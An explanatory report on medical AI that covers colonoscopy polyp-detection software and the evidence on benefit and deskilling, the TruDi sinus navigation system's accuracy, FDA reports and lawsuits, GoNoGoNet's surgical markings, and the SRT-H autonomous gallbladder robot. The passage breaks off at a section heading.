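In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel to look for polyps, which are growths on its lining. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer over many years, so the doctor removes them. Detection software marks possible polyps on the video. The doctor may have only a second or two to notice a mark but, unlike a pilot with a collision warning, can stop and look again. The software helps doctors find more adenomas, but most of the extra ones are tiny, and no trial has shown that finding them prevents cancer. A Polish study suggests that doctors who use the software may get worse at finding adenomas without it.

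### Marking polyps on live video

The doctor does most of the searching while slowly pulling the camera back through the bowel, which takes about ten minutes. In each video frame, the software uses a neural network trained on images of polyps to score the places where a polyp might be. If a score passes a threshold, the software draws a box around the spot on the doctor's screen, and some products also make a sound. The doctor looks more closely and decides whether to remove anything, so the software is decision support.

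Ten minutes of video at 25 frames a second contains 15,000 frames. A network that wrongly marks 1% of them would produce 150 false marks, many of them brief flickers. Developers can hide most flickers by showing a box only after several marked frames in a row, but waiting for five frames delays the box by nearly 0.2 seconds.

Delay matters because the camera keeps moving. Suppose the view moves along the bowel wall at 20 mm a second and passes a polyp 5 mm wide. A box drawn one second late appears 20 mm away from the polyp, or four times its width. By then the polyp may be behind a fold or out of the picture, and the doctor sees a box around healthy tissue and dismisses it as a false alarm. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the box is off by only 2 mm and still overlaps the polyp.

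Doctors miss polyps either because they don't recognise them on the screen or because the camera never shows them (Xu, 2026, *Comparative Efficacy of Different AI Systems for Polyp Detection by Size*). Detection software helps only with the first problem, so the doctor still has to clean the bowel wall and look behind its folds.

### More adenomas, mostly tiny ones

In 2024, Soleymanjahi, Huebner and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Polyp Detection*, pooled 44 randomised trials with 36,201 cases. The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. They also counted advanced growths, which are larger or look more dangerous under a microscope:

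| Result | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies with at least one adenoma | 36.7% | 44.7% |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Colonoscopies with at least one advanced growth | 11.5% | 12.7% |
| Advanced growths per colonoscopy | 0.15 | 0.16 |

In 100 colonoscopies, the software helps doctors find adenomas in about eight more patients and advanced growths in about one more. Doctors also remove almost 20 more polyps that could not have become cancer. Each examination takes about half a minute longer.

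Xu pooled 13 trials that reported polyps by size and found that nearly all the gain came from polyps of 5 mm or less. The results for these polyps varied so much between trials that Xu rated the evidence as very uncertain.

Doctors who already find many adenomas seem to gain little from AI assistance. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* reports a randomised trial in which highly experienced doctors did no better with the software. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested such software on 1,356 people in Taiwan. Detection rose significantly only among people with a positive stool test for hidden blood. The extra adenomas were mostly tiny, but under US guidelines they meant more frequent follow-up.

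### Why finding more polyps may not prevent more cancer

Patients of doctors with high adenoma detection rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. This is the main reason to expect the software to benefit patients, but the link may not hold when software raises the rate. A doctor with a high rate probably inspects the bowel carefully and finds dangerous growths as well as tiny ones. Software that mainly helps find tiny ones can raise another doctor's rate to the same level without protecting patients as well. Similarly, reducing low blood pressure during surgery does not necessarily improve patients' outcomes.

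Most tiny adenomas don't become cancer in the patient's lifetime. Removing these is overdiagnosis, because the patient gets treatment and follow-up for something harmless. Doctors can't tell which adenomas are harmless, so they remove them all and ask many of the patients to return for another colonoscopy.

None of the 44 trials measured cancer or deaths from it, so researchers estimated these with a computer model of 100,000 people aged 60 to 69. Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues, in *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, give its results over ten years:

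| Per 10,000 people | Without software | With software | 95% confidence interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancers | 82 | 71 | 35 fewer to 17 more |
| Deaths from bowel cancer | 15 | 13 | 10 fewer to 18 more |
| People needing follow-up colonoscopies | 2,645 | 3,280 | 582 to 688 more |

The extra follow-up is far more certain than the reduction in cancer. The 11 prevented cancers may be an overestimate, because the model relied on the observed link between doctors' detection rates and their patients' later cancers. If the extra adenomas that the software finds are less dangerous than those that careful doctors find, the software will prevent fewer cancers than the model estimated. ACCEPT, a large trial under way in several countries, may eventually show whether the software reduces cancer.

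### Three guidelines from the same evidence

In March 2025, three expert panels reached different conclusions from the same review of trials and the same model. Their guidelines were *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025), in the medical journal BMJ; the American Gastroenterological Association's *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy* (2025); and one by Bretthauer and colleagues for the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE).

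| Panel | Recommendation | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| BMJ | Weakly against routine use | Small, uncertain benefits and likely burdens for many patients |
| AGA | None for or against | Very uncertain effect on cancer and deaths |
| ESGE | Weakly for use in screening and follow-up | Most informed patients would value a possible reduction in cancer |

The panels disagreed mainly about values. About 58 extra people would be in follow-up for each cancer prevented (635 divided by 11). The case for the software depends on whether the estimate of 11 prevented cancers is right, and whether preventing one cancer justifies the extra colonoscopies, worry and inconvenience for those 58 people.

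Even within the ESGE panel, 13 members voted for the software and six against. Shahnaz Sultan, who led the AGA panel according to The Hospitalist (2025), also co-wrote the BMJ guideline. The three panels' weak recommendations left doctors and patients room to decide for themselves. The AGA planned to update its guideline within one to two years.

### The fall in detection at four Polish centres

These guidelines compare colonoscopies with and without the software, as if a doctor's own ability stayed the same. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption at four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late 2021 as part of ACCEPT. The software was automatically on for some days and off for others. The study compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months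 before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations after the change.

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had practised for an average of 27.6 years. Their detection rate without the software fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5:

| Period | Software | Colonoscopies | With at least one adenoma |
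|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | Not available | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | On | 734 | 25.3% |

After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower in the second period. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors came to rely on the software and were less attentive without it. This would be a lasting effect of automation bias, which usually refers to behaviour while a machine is running. An earlier eye-tracking experiment found that doctors moved their eyes less when such software was on.

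If this explanation is right, randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of the software. In colonoscopies performed after its introduction, detection was 2.9 percentage points higher with the software than without it. But even with the software, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had on their own a few months earlier, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. In many trials the same doctors work with and without the software, so their performance without it may already have declined. ACP's *AI-assisted colonoscopy does not improve detection of advanced neoplasias* (2024) quotes a proposal from Soleymanjahi's team to assign doctors rather than patients at random, which would avoid this problem.

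The same figures also fit a simpler explanation, in which something else lowered detection on all days and the software made up for part of the drop. An obvious candidate is the suspension of Poland's bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, after which the centres used the free capacity to examine more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, not counting the first 100 at each centre. Doctors may have hurried, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers could not check whether doctors had hurried because they had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel.

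The patients in the two periods also differed. Budzyń and colleagues point out that the second group had more men, who tend to have more adenomas, so detection should have risen. But that group was younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and adenomas become much more common with age. The analysis adjusted for age only by separating patients under 60 from the rest, so it may not have fully accounted for this difference.

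The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors, though the drop among the men could easily be due to chance. The women performed only about a quarter of the colonoscopies but accounted for about two-thirds of the drop in detections. Rates also fell further at centres where they were higher at the start, which would happen if some of those starting rates had been high by chance.

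Finally, the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy stayed almost the same, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after. If finding extra tiny adenomas does little to prevent cancer, missing them may do little harm. Both figures are based on few cases, though, and a doctor who overlooks small adenomas might eventually overlook a dangerous one.

A comparison with similar centres that did not introduce the software would have helped separate its effect from that of the suspension of screening, which would have affected all the centres. Without that comparison, the study gives reason to investigate loss of skill but is weak evidence that the software caused it. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of skill loss from medical AI. It also lists changes over time, changes in patients and seasonal differences as possible explanations for the study's result.

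### Later studies found no lasting loss

The best follow-up so far is a Norwegian trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before using the software, while using it, and after the researchers had taken it away. The main measure was how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

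| Doctors | Before | With software | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped only the inexperienced doctors. The small rise that remained afterwards almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few colonoscopies in the last phase. Neither group showed a significant loss of skill, and three of the experienced doctors got better while three got worse.

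This is reassuring, but it does not refute the Polish study. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software, while the Polish doctors used it on some days and not others. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the software is gone. The Norwegian measure also ignores polyps under 5 mm, which make up most of the extra polyps found with the software, so it could miss a decline in detecting them. The experienced doctors also got no benefit from the software, so they had little reason to depend on it.

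Chance could also have hidden a loss among the experienced doctors, since the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and others, in which detection without the software did not decline. Doctors who already found many adenomas improved faster. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it a "reassuring signal". But doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide some harm caused by the software. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with the software later did better colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

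### When the doctor is the fallback

Doctors can correct the software's mistakes by ignoring a box drawn around something that isn't a polyp, or by finding a polyp the software has not marked. They can also take over if it breaks down. Both roles depend on the same skill, which is recognizing polyps without the software's help.

If the software and the doctor miss polyps independently, the share that both miss is

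share missed = (1 − share the software marks) × (1 − share the doctor would find alone)

Suppose a doctor finds 80% of visible polyps alone, and later only 60% after losing practice. The software normally marks 90%, but only 50% after the hospital buys a new camera with a different picture:

| Software | Missed by a doctor who finds 80% | Missed by a doctor who finds 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 2% | 4% |
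| Degraded by the new camera | 10% | 20% |
| Switched off | 20% | 40% |

While the software works, a doctor who has lost skill misses only two more polyps in 100, so hardly anyone would notice the loss. The doctor misses ten more when the software gets worse and 20 more when it is off. In practice doctors would miss more than this, because a flat polyp that is hard for the doctor to see is probably hard for the software to detect too.

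A missed polyp also gives no sign that anything went wrong. An anaesthetist who ignores a correct warning sees the blood pressure fall within minutes, but a patient with a missed adenoma goes home well and may develop cancer years later. A hospital therefore has to measure detection without the software. By the rule of thumb used earlier for SMART, reliably detecting a fall in the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4% takes about 840 colonoscopies in each period. The Polish doctors averaged about 40 each before the software arrived, so a hospital could detect a decline of that size across a large group but not in one doctor.

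Some experts doubt that losing a skill matters if the machine does the job well. In Rosenbluth's *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, Robert Wachter, who heads the medical department at the University of California, San Francisco, notes that the stethoscope also made older skills obsolete. Omer Ahmad, a London gastroenterologist who published an editorial alongside the Polish study, replies that AI is different because its performance can change over time and people must keep supervising it. Ahmad's argument is stronger for colonoscopy, because a doctor still has to steer the camera and remove polyps.

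### Remedies that nobody has properly tested

The Polish doctors regularly practiced without the software, much as researchers recommend that pilots practice manual flying. The software was off in 47% of the colonoscopies counted after its introduction. If the software did cause the fall, this practice was not enough to prevent it. The doctors may also have needed feedback, because practice teaches little if nobody tells them what they missed.

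Budzyń and colleagues suggest software that explains its marks, and "cognitive forcing", which makes doctors commit to their own judgement before they see the software's. Cognitive forcing is awkward on live video, because hiding the software's marks until the doctor has looked creates the delay that developers try to avoid. A centre could instead ask doctors to mark polyps on recorded videos before showing them the software's answers. Other programs give doctors feedback on how well they inspect the bowel wall. *Computer-aided quality assurance versus standard colonoscopy* (Cold, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reviews randomised trials of these programs, but the trials compare detection with and without feedback and do not test whether feedback prevents a loss of skill.

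Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving the detection software mainly to trainees and doctors early in their careers, because they benefit most. These doctors have also had the least time to learn to find polyps without it. A trial could randomly assign trainees to one of three groups: those who always use the software, those who use it but have regular days without it and receive feedback, and those who never use it. All the trainees would then be tested without the software.

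## AI-assisted navigation in sinus surgery

A sinus surgeon cannot see an artery behind bone, and so cannot check its position by eye the way a doctor can recheck a marked spot on a colonoscopy video. A navigation system helps by showing the tip of the surgeon's instrument on a scan of the patient's head. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to its TruDi Navigation System. The FDA has since received many more reports of malfunctions and injuries than before, and two patients who had strokes are suing. The reports cannot show whether machine learning caused the problems, because they don't include the number of successful operations or what the software was doing when problems occurred.

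### Matching the scan to the patient

Before the operation, a CT scan maps the bones and air spaces of the patient's head in three dimensions. In the operating room, a pad near the head generates a magnetic field, which induces a current in a small sensor in the instrument's tip. The system uses that current to calculate where the tip is in the room.

Registration then links the room to the scan. The surgeon touches or traces points on the patient's face with a probe, and the software looks for the rotation R and shift t that best fit those points to the face in the scan:

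position in the scan = R × position in the room + t

The system applies the same rotation and shift to the instrument's tip and draws it on the scan. A second sensor, fixed to the patient's forehead, lets the system correct for head movements.

A good fit on the face does not guarantee a good fit deeper in the head. If the rotation is wrong by one degree, a point 80 mm from the centre of rotation is off by 1.4 mm (80 × sin 1°). Surgeons therefore check the system by touching a landmark they can see and comparing it with the display. They may also have to wait for the display to catch up. According to an FDA summary of TruDi's third version, republished by the software consultancy Innolitics, the system updates the position ten times a second. At that rate, an instrument tip moving at 20 mm a second travels 2 mm between updates.

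### What 2 mm means next to an artery

The bone between the nose and the brain is less than a millimetre thick in places, and the same is true of the bone over the carotid arteries, which supply the brain and run along the walls of the deepest sinus. A hole in the bone beneath the brain can let the fluid around the brain leak out, and a torn carotid artery can cause a stroke or fatal bleeding.

TruDi's accuracy specification is 2 mm root mean square, meaning the square root of the average squared error. In a simulated operation, the third version had an average error of 1.2 mm. Neither figure is a maximum. If errors follow a normal distribution and are equally likely in every direction, the part of the error that points towards the artery has a standard deviation of 2/√3, or about 1.15 mm, at the specification limit. The chance that the tip has already reached the artery is then:

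| Distance to the artery on the screen | Typical error of 2 mm | Typical error of 1.2 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 19% | 7% |
| 2 mm | 4% | 0.2% |
| 3 mm | 0.5% | less than 0.01% |

Registration errors tend to persist through an operation, so looking at the screen repeatedly does not reduce them. Large errors are probably also more common than the table suggests, because someone can bump the forehead sensor or use a badly calibrated instrument. A surgeon can therefore use navigation to identify which sinus the instrument is in, but not to judge whether it is safe to push one millimetre further.

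### What machine learning added

Acclarent (2021) announced two new functions. TruSeg labels structures such as the eyes and brain on the CT scan, and the system alerts the surgeon when a tracked instrument comes close to one. TruPath calculates the shortest route that reaches a target without crossing bone. The company said the package used a machine-learning algorithm, but it did not say that machine learning tracked the instrument. According to the FDA summary, both the second and third versions track the instrument electromagnetically.

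A wrong label and a wrong tip position are separate faults, but their effects can add up. Suppose the system is set to alert the surgeon when the tip is 3 mm from an artery. If the label puts the artery's edge 1 mm too deep, and the display shows the tip 2 mm too far from the artery, the alert comes only when the tip touches the artery. A surgeon who takes the absence of an alert to mean that the tip is safe makes what studies of automation bias call an omission error.

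The third version lets surgeons edit the labels by hand, which helps only if they notice a mistake. The FDA cleared it in July 2023 without clinical data, based on laboratory tests and its similarity to the second version. The summary reports how accurately the system locates the instrument but not how accurately it labels anatomy.

### The reported injuries and the two lawsuits

Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) counted the reports about TruDi in the FDA's files. In the roughly three years before the company added AI, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. From then until November 2025, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, in which at least ten people were injured. The FDA has not confirmed any of these reports.

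Most of the injury reports allege that TruDi misled surgeons about the position of their instruments. In one, a surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull, and in another, fluid from around the brain leaked from the patient's nose. Two more describe strokes after damage to a major artery. Tracking determines the displayed position of the instrument's tip, so faulty machine learning is not the most obvious explanation. But Acclarent had to change the software to add the new functions, and such a change can introduce faults elsewhere.

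Both stroke patients had a sinuplasty, in which a surgeon inflates a small balloon to widen the opening of a sinus. Erin Ralph had hers in Fort Worth, Texas, in June 2022. She alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, who injured a carotid artery. Her lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he had no idea he was near the artery. Donna Fernihough had the same operation in May 2023 and also had a stroke after a carotid artery was damaged.

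The same surgeon performed both operations, so the two cases share his technique and perhaps his equipment, and are not fully independent evidence about the device. He had been a paid consultant to Acclarent since 2014. Fernihough alleges that the surgeon warned the company about unresolved problems before it added AI, but Reuters could not confirm this.

Fernihough also alleges that Acclarent wanted AI as a marketing tool and set a goal of "only 80% accuracy" for some of the new technology. A court order bars the public from seeing the evidence she submitted. The figure means little unless we know what Acclarent was measuring. If the software labels 80% of the cross-section of an artery 5 mm wide and misses only a thin rim, it places the edge about a quarter of a millimetre off. But it would miss the artery completely in one patient in five if the figure means that it finds the artery in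 80% of patients.

Acclarent denies the allegations in both lawsuits and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it. The 2023 FDA summary does name Biosense Webster, another Johnson & Johnson company, as the applicant. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between TruDi or its AI and any alleged injury. It said the reports showed only that surgeons had been using TruDi when something went wrong.

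The courts have so far dealt with access to evidence. eDiscovery Today's *Mandamus Relief Granted for Presuit Deposition and Production Order* (2024) describes Ralph's attempt to question Acclarent and obtain documents before she sued. A trial court allowed it, but an appeals court ordered that decision reversed. Justice Walker (2024) wrote in *In re Acclarent, Inc* that the trial court had abused its discretion. In February 2026, Mealey's *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (2026) reported that a federal judge in Fort Worth had told the parties in an AI surgery case, apparently Fernihough's, to try to settle a dispute over evidence themselves. Both lawsuits were still under way that month, and no court had ruled on what caused the strokes.

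### Why a ninefold rise proves so little

Eight reports in three years is about 2.7 a year, and 100 in four years is 25 a year, roughly nine times as many. Chance is a poor explanation for so large a rise, because the old rate would have produced only about 11 reports in four years. But three things determine the number of reports:

reports = operations × chance of a problem per operation × share of problems reported

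If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often, the number of reports would rise ninefold with no change in the risk to each patient. The same would happen if use tripled and staff became three times as likely to report a problem. Suppose surgeons performed 4,000 operations with TruDi before the change, so that there were two reports per 1,000 operations. The 100 later reports could then mean any of the following:

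| Operations after the change | Reports per 1,000 operations | Change in the reporting rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 4 | Doubled |
| 50,000 | 2 | None |
| 100,000 | 1 | Halved |

These operation numbers are invented, because the FDA's database does not contain the real ones. ENTtoday's *What are the adverse events related to balloon sinuplasty (BSP)?* lists the same problem among the limitations of a study of balloon sinuplasty reports, which lacked the total number of devices that surgeons had used without complications.

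Use of TruDi probably grew. It went on sale in 2018, so the earlier period includes its first months on the market and the spring of 2020, when hospitals postponed planned operations because of COVID-19. The share of problems that were reported may also have changed. In a 2023 recall notice, Acclarent asked hospitals to report any problems with the affected equipment, and publicity about a lawsuit can prompt more reports. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about one incident.

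The injury counts are even weaker evidence, because increased use of TruDi could explain why most of the injuries came later. If surgeons had used TruDi equally often each year and the risk per operation had not changed, the chance of at most one of the 11 injuries falling in the first three years would be about 2%. If yearly use had tripled after 2021, with the same risk per operation, that chance would be about 32%.

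Sinus navigation systems also had problems before they used machine learning. *Adverse Events Associated With Image-Guided Sinus Navigation in Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2022) analyses 1,565 FDA reports on such systems from 2018 onwards. In 2021, Acclarent called TruDi the first and only such system with AI, so most of these reports presumably concern systems without it. The reports describe 1,857 problems, including 427 cases of imprecision and 14 leaks of the fluid around the brain. The odds of a leak were 16.5 times as high with imprecision as with other device problems, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.66 to 74.

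Of those 1,857 problems, 23 (1.2%) were injuries or other complications in patients. For TruDi, Reuters counted at least ten injured people in about 100 reports. This higher share does not necessarily mean that TruDi is less safe, because 28% of the problems in the study were systems that did not work. If other manufacturers report such breakdowns more often than Acclarent did, injuries will make up a smaller share of their reports even if their systems are no safer.

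### Faults that had nothing to do with learning

Some of the reports may reflect ordinary faults in TruDi's hardware and software. On 12 November 2021, six weeks after announcing the AI functions, Acclarent began recalling 1,543 suction instruments. RegDataLab (2021), which republishes FDA recall records, lists incorrect calibration as the reason and carotid artery damage as a possible result. The range of tracked instruments also grew when the FDA cleared a new TruDi shaver blade in July 2022 (FDA, 2022).

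Another recall, FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023), concerns software version 2.3.1, which displayed the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. Acclarent asked hospitals to stop using the curette with the system until they had installed version 2.3.2. The FDA gave the cause as a "software design change", which supports the concern that changing the software can make tracking worse, but it did not mention AI.

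In October 2025, Integra recalled 1,198 adapters because some combinations of adapter and forehead sensor might not meet the accuracy specification, according to RegDataLab (2025). None of the three recalls clearly explains the two strokes. The first two involved suction instruments and curettes, not the sinuplasty balloon, and it is not publicly known whether the surgeon used the affected adapters.

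### What investigators would need to know

Four kinds of record would make the reports much more useful:

| Record | Question it would help answer |
|---|---|
| Number of operations, including those without problems | Did the risk per operation rise? |
| Software version | Did problems begin with a particular update? |
| Whether labelling and alerts were on | Could machine learning have played any part? |
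| Log of the tip's position, the registration and any alerts | What did the surgeon see and hear? |

After an injury, investigators could compare the log with a new scan of the damage. If the display had shown the instrument tip away from the damage, they would check the tracking and registration. If the tip's position was right but the software had labelled the artery in the wrong place, they would suspect the machine learning. If both were right, they would look at how the surgeon used the information. Investigators of the Überlingen collision could do a similar analysis because they knew when each crew had received each instruction.

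Such a log may not exist for the two stroke patients. Both had surgery before the FDA cleared TruDi's third version, and according to the summary, the second version could not archive patient data. The third version can, but the summary does not specify whether the archive includes the instrument's path.

Even with complete records, comparing operations with the AI functions on and off could mislead, because surgeons may turn them on for the most difficult cases. A hospital could avoid this bias by choosing at random which operations use them. It could then measure how well the labels match an expert's and how close instruments come to structures that are dangerous to injure, instead of waiting for rare injuries.

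### Recalls and reviewers across AI devices

TruDi is one of at least 1,357 devices with AI that the FDA has authorized. In a research letter published in JAMA Health Forum in August 2025, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 such devices to 182 recalls. According to Reuters' summary, 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, about twice the rate for all devices authorized under similar rules.

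Early recalls suggest that manufacturers are finding problems that testing before sale missed, but they do not show that AI caused those problems. The recall of TruDi's miscalibrated suction instruments, for example, would count as a recall of an AI-enabled product even though the fault was in the calibration. Many recalls are corrections, such as software updates, and hospitals keep using the device afterward.

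Reports about other AI devices are similarly hard to interpret. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list. At least 115 of these reports mentioned software, algorithms or programming. At least 16 reports alleged that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed the 16 cases and said its device had missed only one event. The company has an interest in that conclusion and did not fully explain the other cases, but its review shows that the number of reports can differ greatly from the number of confirmed faults.

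The FDA now has fewer specialists to investigate such questions. Five current and former agency scientists told Reuters about losses that began in early 2025. A unit that tested medical imaging software lost about 15 of its 40 AI scientists, who were laid off or chose to leave. They had tried to "break" devices' models by testing them in different clinical situations, and had checked whether performance got worse over time. A second unit, which wrote policy on AI devices, lost about a third of its roughly 30 staff. Two former employees said some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled.

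The US health department replied that the FDA holds devices with AI to the same rigorous standards as any other product and is still recruiting specialists. The staff losses cannot explain TruDi's earlier problems, because the FDA had already cleared its third version in 2023. They matter more for devices submitted later and for whether staff have time to investigate reports like those about TruDi.

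### Marking safe and dangerous areas on live video

Other surgical software labels the camera's picture instead of an earlier scan. It avoids registration errors because it doesn't have to match a scan to the patient. It can also follow the anatomy as the surgeon moves or cuts it, but it cannot detect an artery behind bone.

The best-known example is GoNoGoNet, a neural network for keyhole removal of the gallbladder, in which the surgeon must avoid cutting the bile duct. *Artificial Intelligence for Intraoperative Guidance* (Madani, Namazi et al., 2022) describes its development. Expert surgeons marked where it was safe and where it was dangerous to cut on images from 290 videos, gathered in 37 countries. The network was trained on these markings and tested on how well it reproduced them on images it had not seen.

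They measured the agreement by overlap:

overlap = area both marked / area either marked

The average score was about 0.53 for safe areas and 0.71 for dangerous ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Two areas of equal size score 0.53 when they share about 69% of their area, so the safe area on the screen can differ noticeably from the one an expert would draw. The network marked about 80% of the area that the experts considered dangerous. The missing 20% matters little if it is a strip along the outer edge, but could be disastrous if it lies over the bile duct.

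Some of the disagreement may come from the experts, since surgeons do not all draw the boundary of a safe area in the same place. But a network that learns from experts' drawings can learn their mistakes. The experts may be guessing too when inflammation hides the bile duct, which is when a surgeon most needs help.

The test used recorded operations, so it did not show whether surgeons cut more safely with the markings on their screens. They might look more carefully at areas marked dangerous, or they might stop checking areas marked safe. Surgeons injure the bile duct in roughly three of every 1,000 gallbladder removals. A trial would need about 15,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that rate.

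## Autonomous gallbladder surgery by robot

GoNoGoNet marks where it is safe to cut, but the surgeon does the cutting. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that clips and cuts by itself. Its software, the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT-H), completed one part of a gallbladder removal on all eight pig organs in the test. But the organs were outside the body, and eight successes are too few to show that the robot would be safe in a patient.

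### Levels of autonomy in surgical robots

Most surgical robots do very little by themselves. With the da Vinci, a robot that hospitals have bought by the thousand, a surgeon at a console moves hand controls and the robot's arms copy each movement inside the patient. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* describes the most widely used scale of autonomy:

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does |
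|---|---|---|
| 1, robot assistance | Copies the surgeon's movements | Controls everything |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out specific subtasks | Supervises |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Performs entire tasks | Oversees and can intervene |
| 4, high autonomy | Performs complete procedures | Rarely intervenes |
| 5, full autonomy | Performs the surgery alone | Nothing |

In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) used this autonomy scale to classify the surgical robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023. They put 86% of the robots at level 1 and 6% at level 3. They argue that regulators' categories have not kept up with the technology.

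Other reviews assign the numbers differently. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems at level 0, a level that some versions of the scale include for robots with no autonomy. *Surgery 4.0* puts laser eye surgery and robotic bone milling at level 4, because the machine removes tissue by itself once the surgeon has approved a plan. Milling a cavity for an implant is one task within a longer operation, so level 3 in the table above seems to fit it better.

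*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* summarises an international technical report that separates four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. In bone milling, the surgeon selects the plan and the robot executes it. SRT-H's software performs all four functions during its part of the operation, while people watch. It cannot simply follow a plan made in advance, because a gallbladder, unlike bone, stretches and shifts when an instrument pulls on it.

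### The part of the operation SRT-H performs

US surgeons remove more than 700,000 gallbladders a year. The cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery connect the gallbladder to the rest of the body. The surgeon clears away fat and membrane until both are visible, closes each with clips and cuts between the clips. *Expanded Comprehensive Robotic Cholecystectomy Dataset (CRCD)* (2024) divides the operation into 11 steps, and SRT-H performs three of them: clipping the duct, clipping the artery and cutting both.

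Much of the danger lies in the steps before clipping and cutting. According to *Automated Assessment of Critical View of Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2023), bile duct injuries happen mostly because the surgeon mistakes the common bile duct, which must stay intact, for the cystic duct. There are thousands of these injuries a year in the US. Before making SRT-H's training recordings, people dissected each organ by hand until two separate tubes were in clear view. The software therefore learned to clip and cut tubes that someone had already identified, but did not learn to find the right ones itself.

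Other researchers are working on the remaining steps. *Autonomous Dissection in Robotic Cholecystectomy* (Oh, Borgioli et al., 2025) describes a system that cuts the gallbladder away from the liver, which was also tested on pig organs outside the body.

### Learning from 18,000 short recordings

SRT-H's developers trained it to imitate the movements people made when the cameras showed a similar scene. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training recordings. Two research assistants trained by a surgical resident used a da Vinci robot to operate on 34 pig organs. They split the work into 17 short tasks. After grasping the gallbladder, they placed three clips on the left tube and cut it, then did the same on the right, returning the tool to a starting position after each clip or cut.

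The assistants made 13,188 recordings of tasks done normally and 5,155 of recoveries. To record a recovery, they deliberately put an instrument in the wrong place, as if it had missed its target, and then corrected the mistake.

These 18,343 recordings total only about 21 hours, or roughly four seconds each. The assistants repeated each task many times on the same organ, using clips that did not lock and scissors they did not fully close. One assistant made 94% of the recordings. The software therefore had many examples of each movement, but only 34 examples of anatomy and mostly one person's way of operating.

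Two models share the work. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* explains that the high-level model, or planner, processes the five latest images from the main camera every three seconds. It then outputs three things:

- the next task in words, such as placing the second clip on the left tube
- a yes-or-no flag for whether the robot needs to correct a mistake
- a correction in words, such as moving the right arm to the right

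The low-level model receives the correction if the flag is "yes" and the task otherwise. It combines that text with images from the main camera and two small cameras on the instruments, and generates about the next two seconds of movement.

Correction matters because one failed task can ruin the whole sequence. If each of the 17 tasks independently succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that all succeed is 0.99^17, or 84%. At 95% per task, it is 42%.

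The planner identified the right task 97% of the time and set the flag correctly 95% of the time, but it chose the right correction only 70% of the time. At 20 outputs a minute, a 5% error rate means about one wrong flag a minute. Most of these errors do little harm because a new instruction follows three seconds later, but the robot cannot undo a cut.

### Eight successes in eight trials

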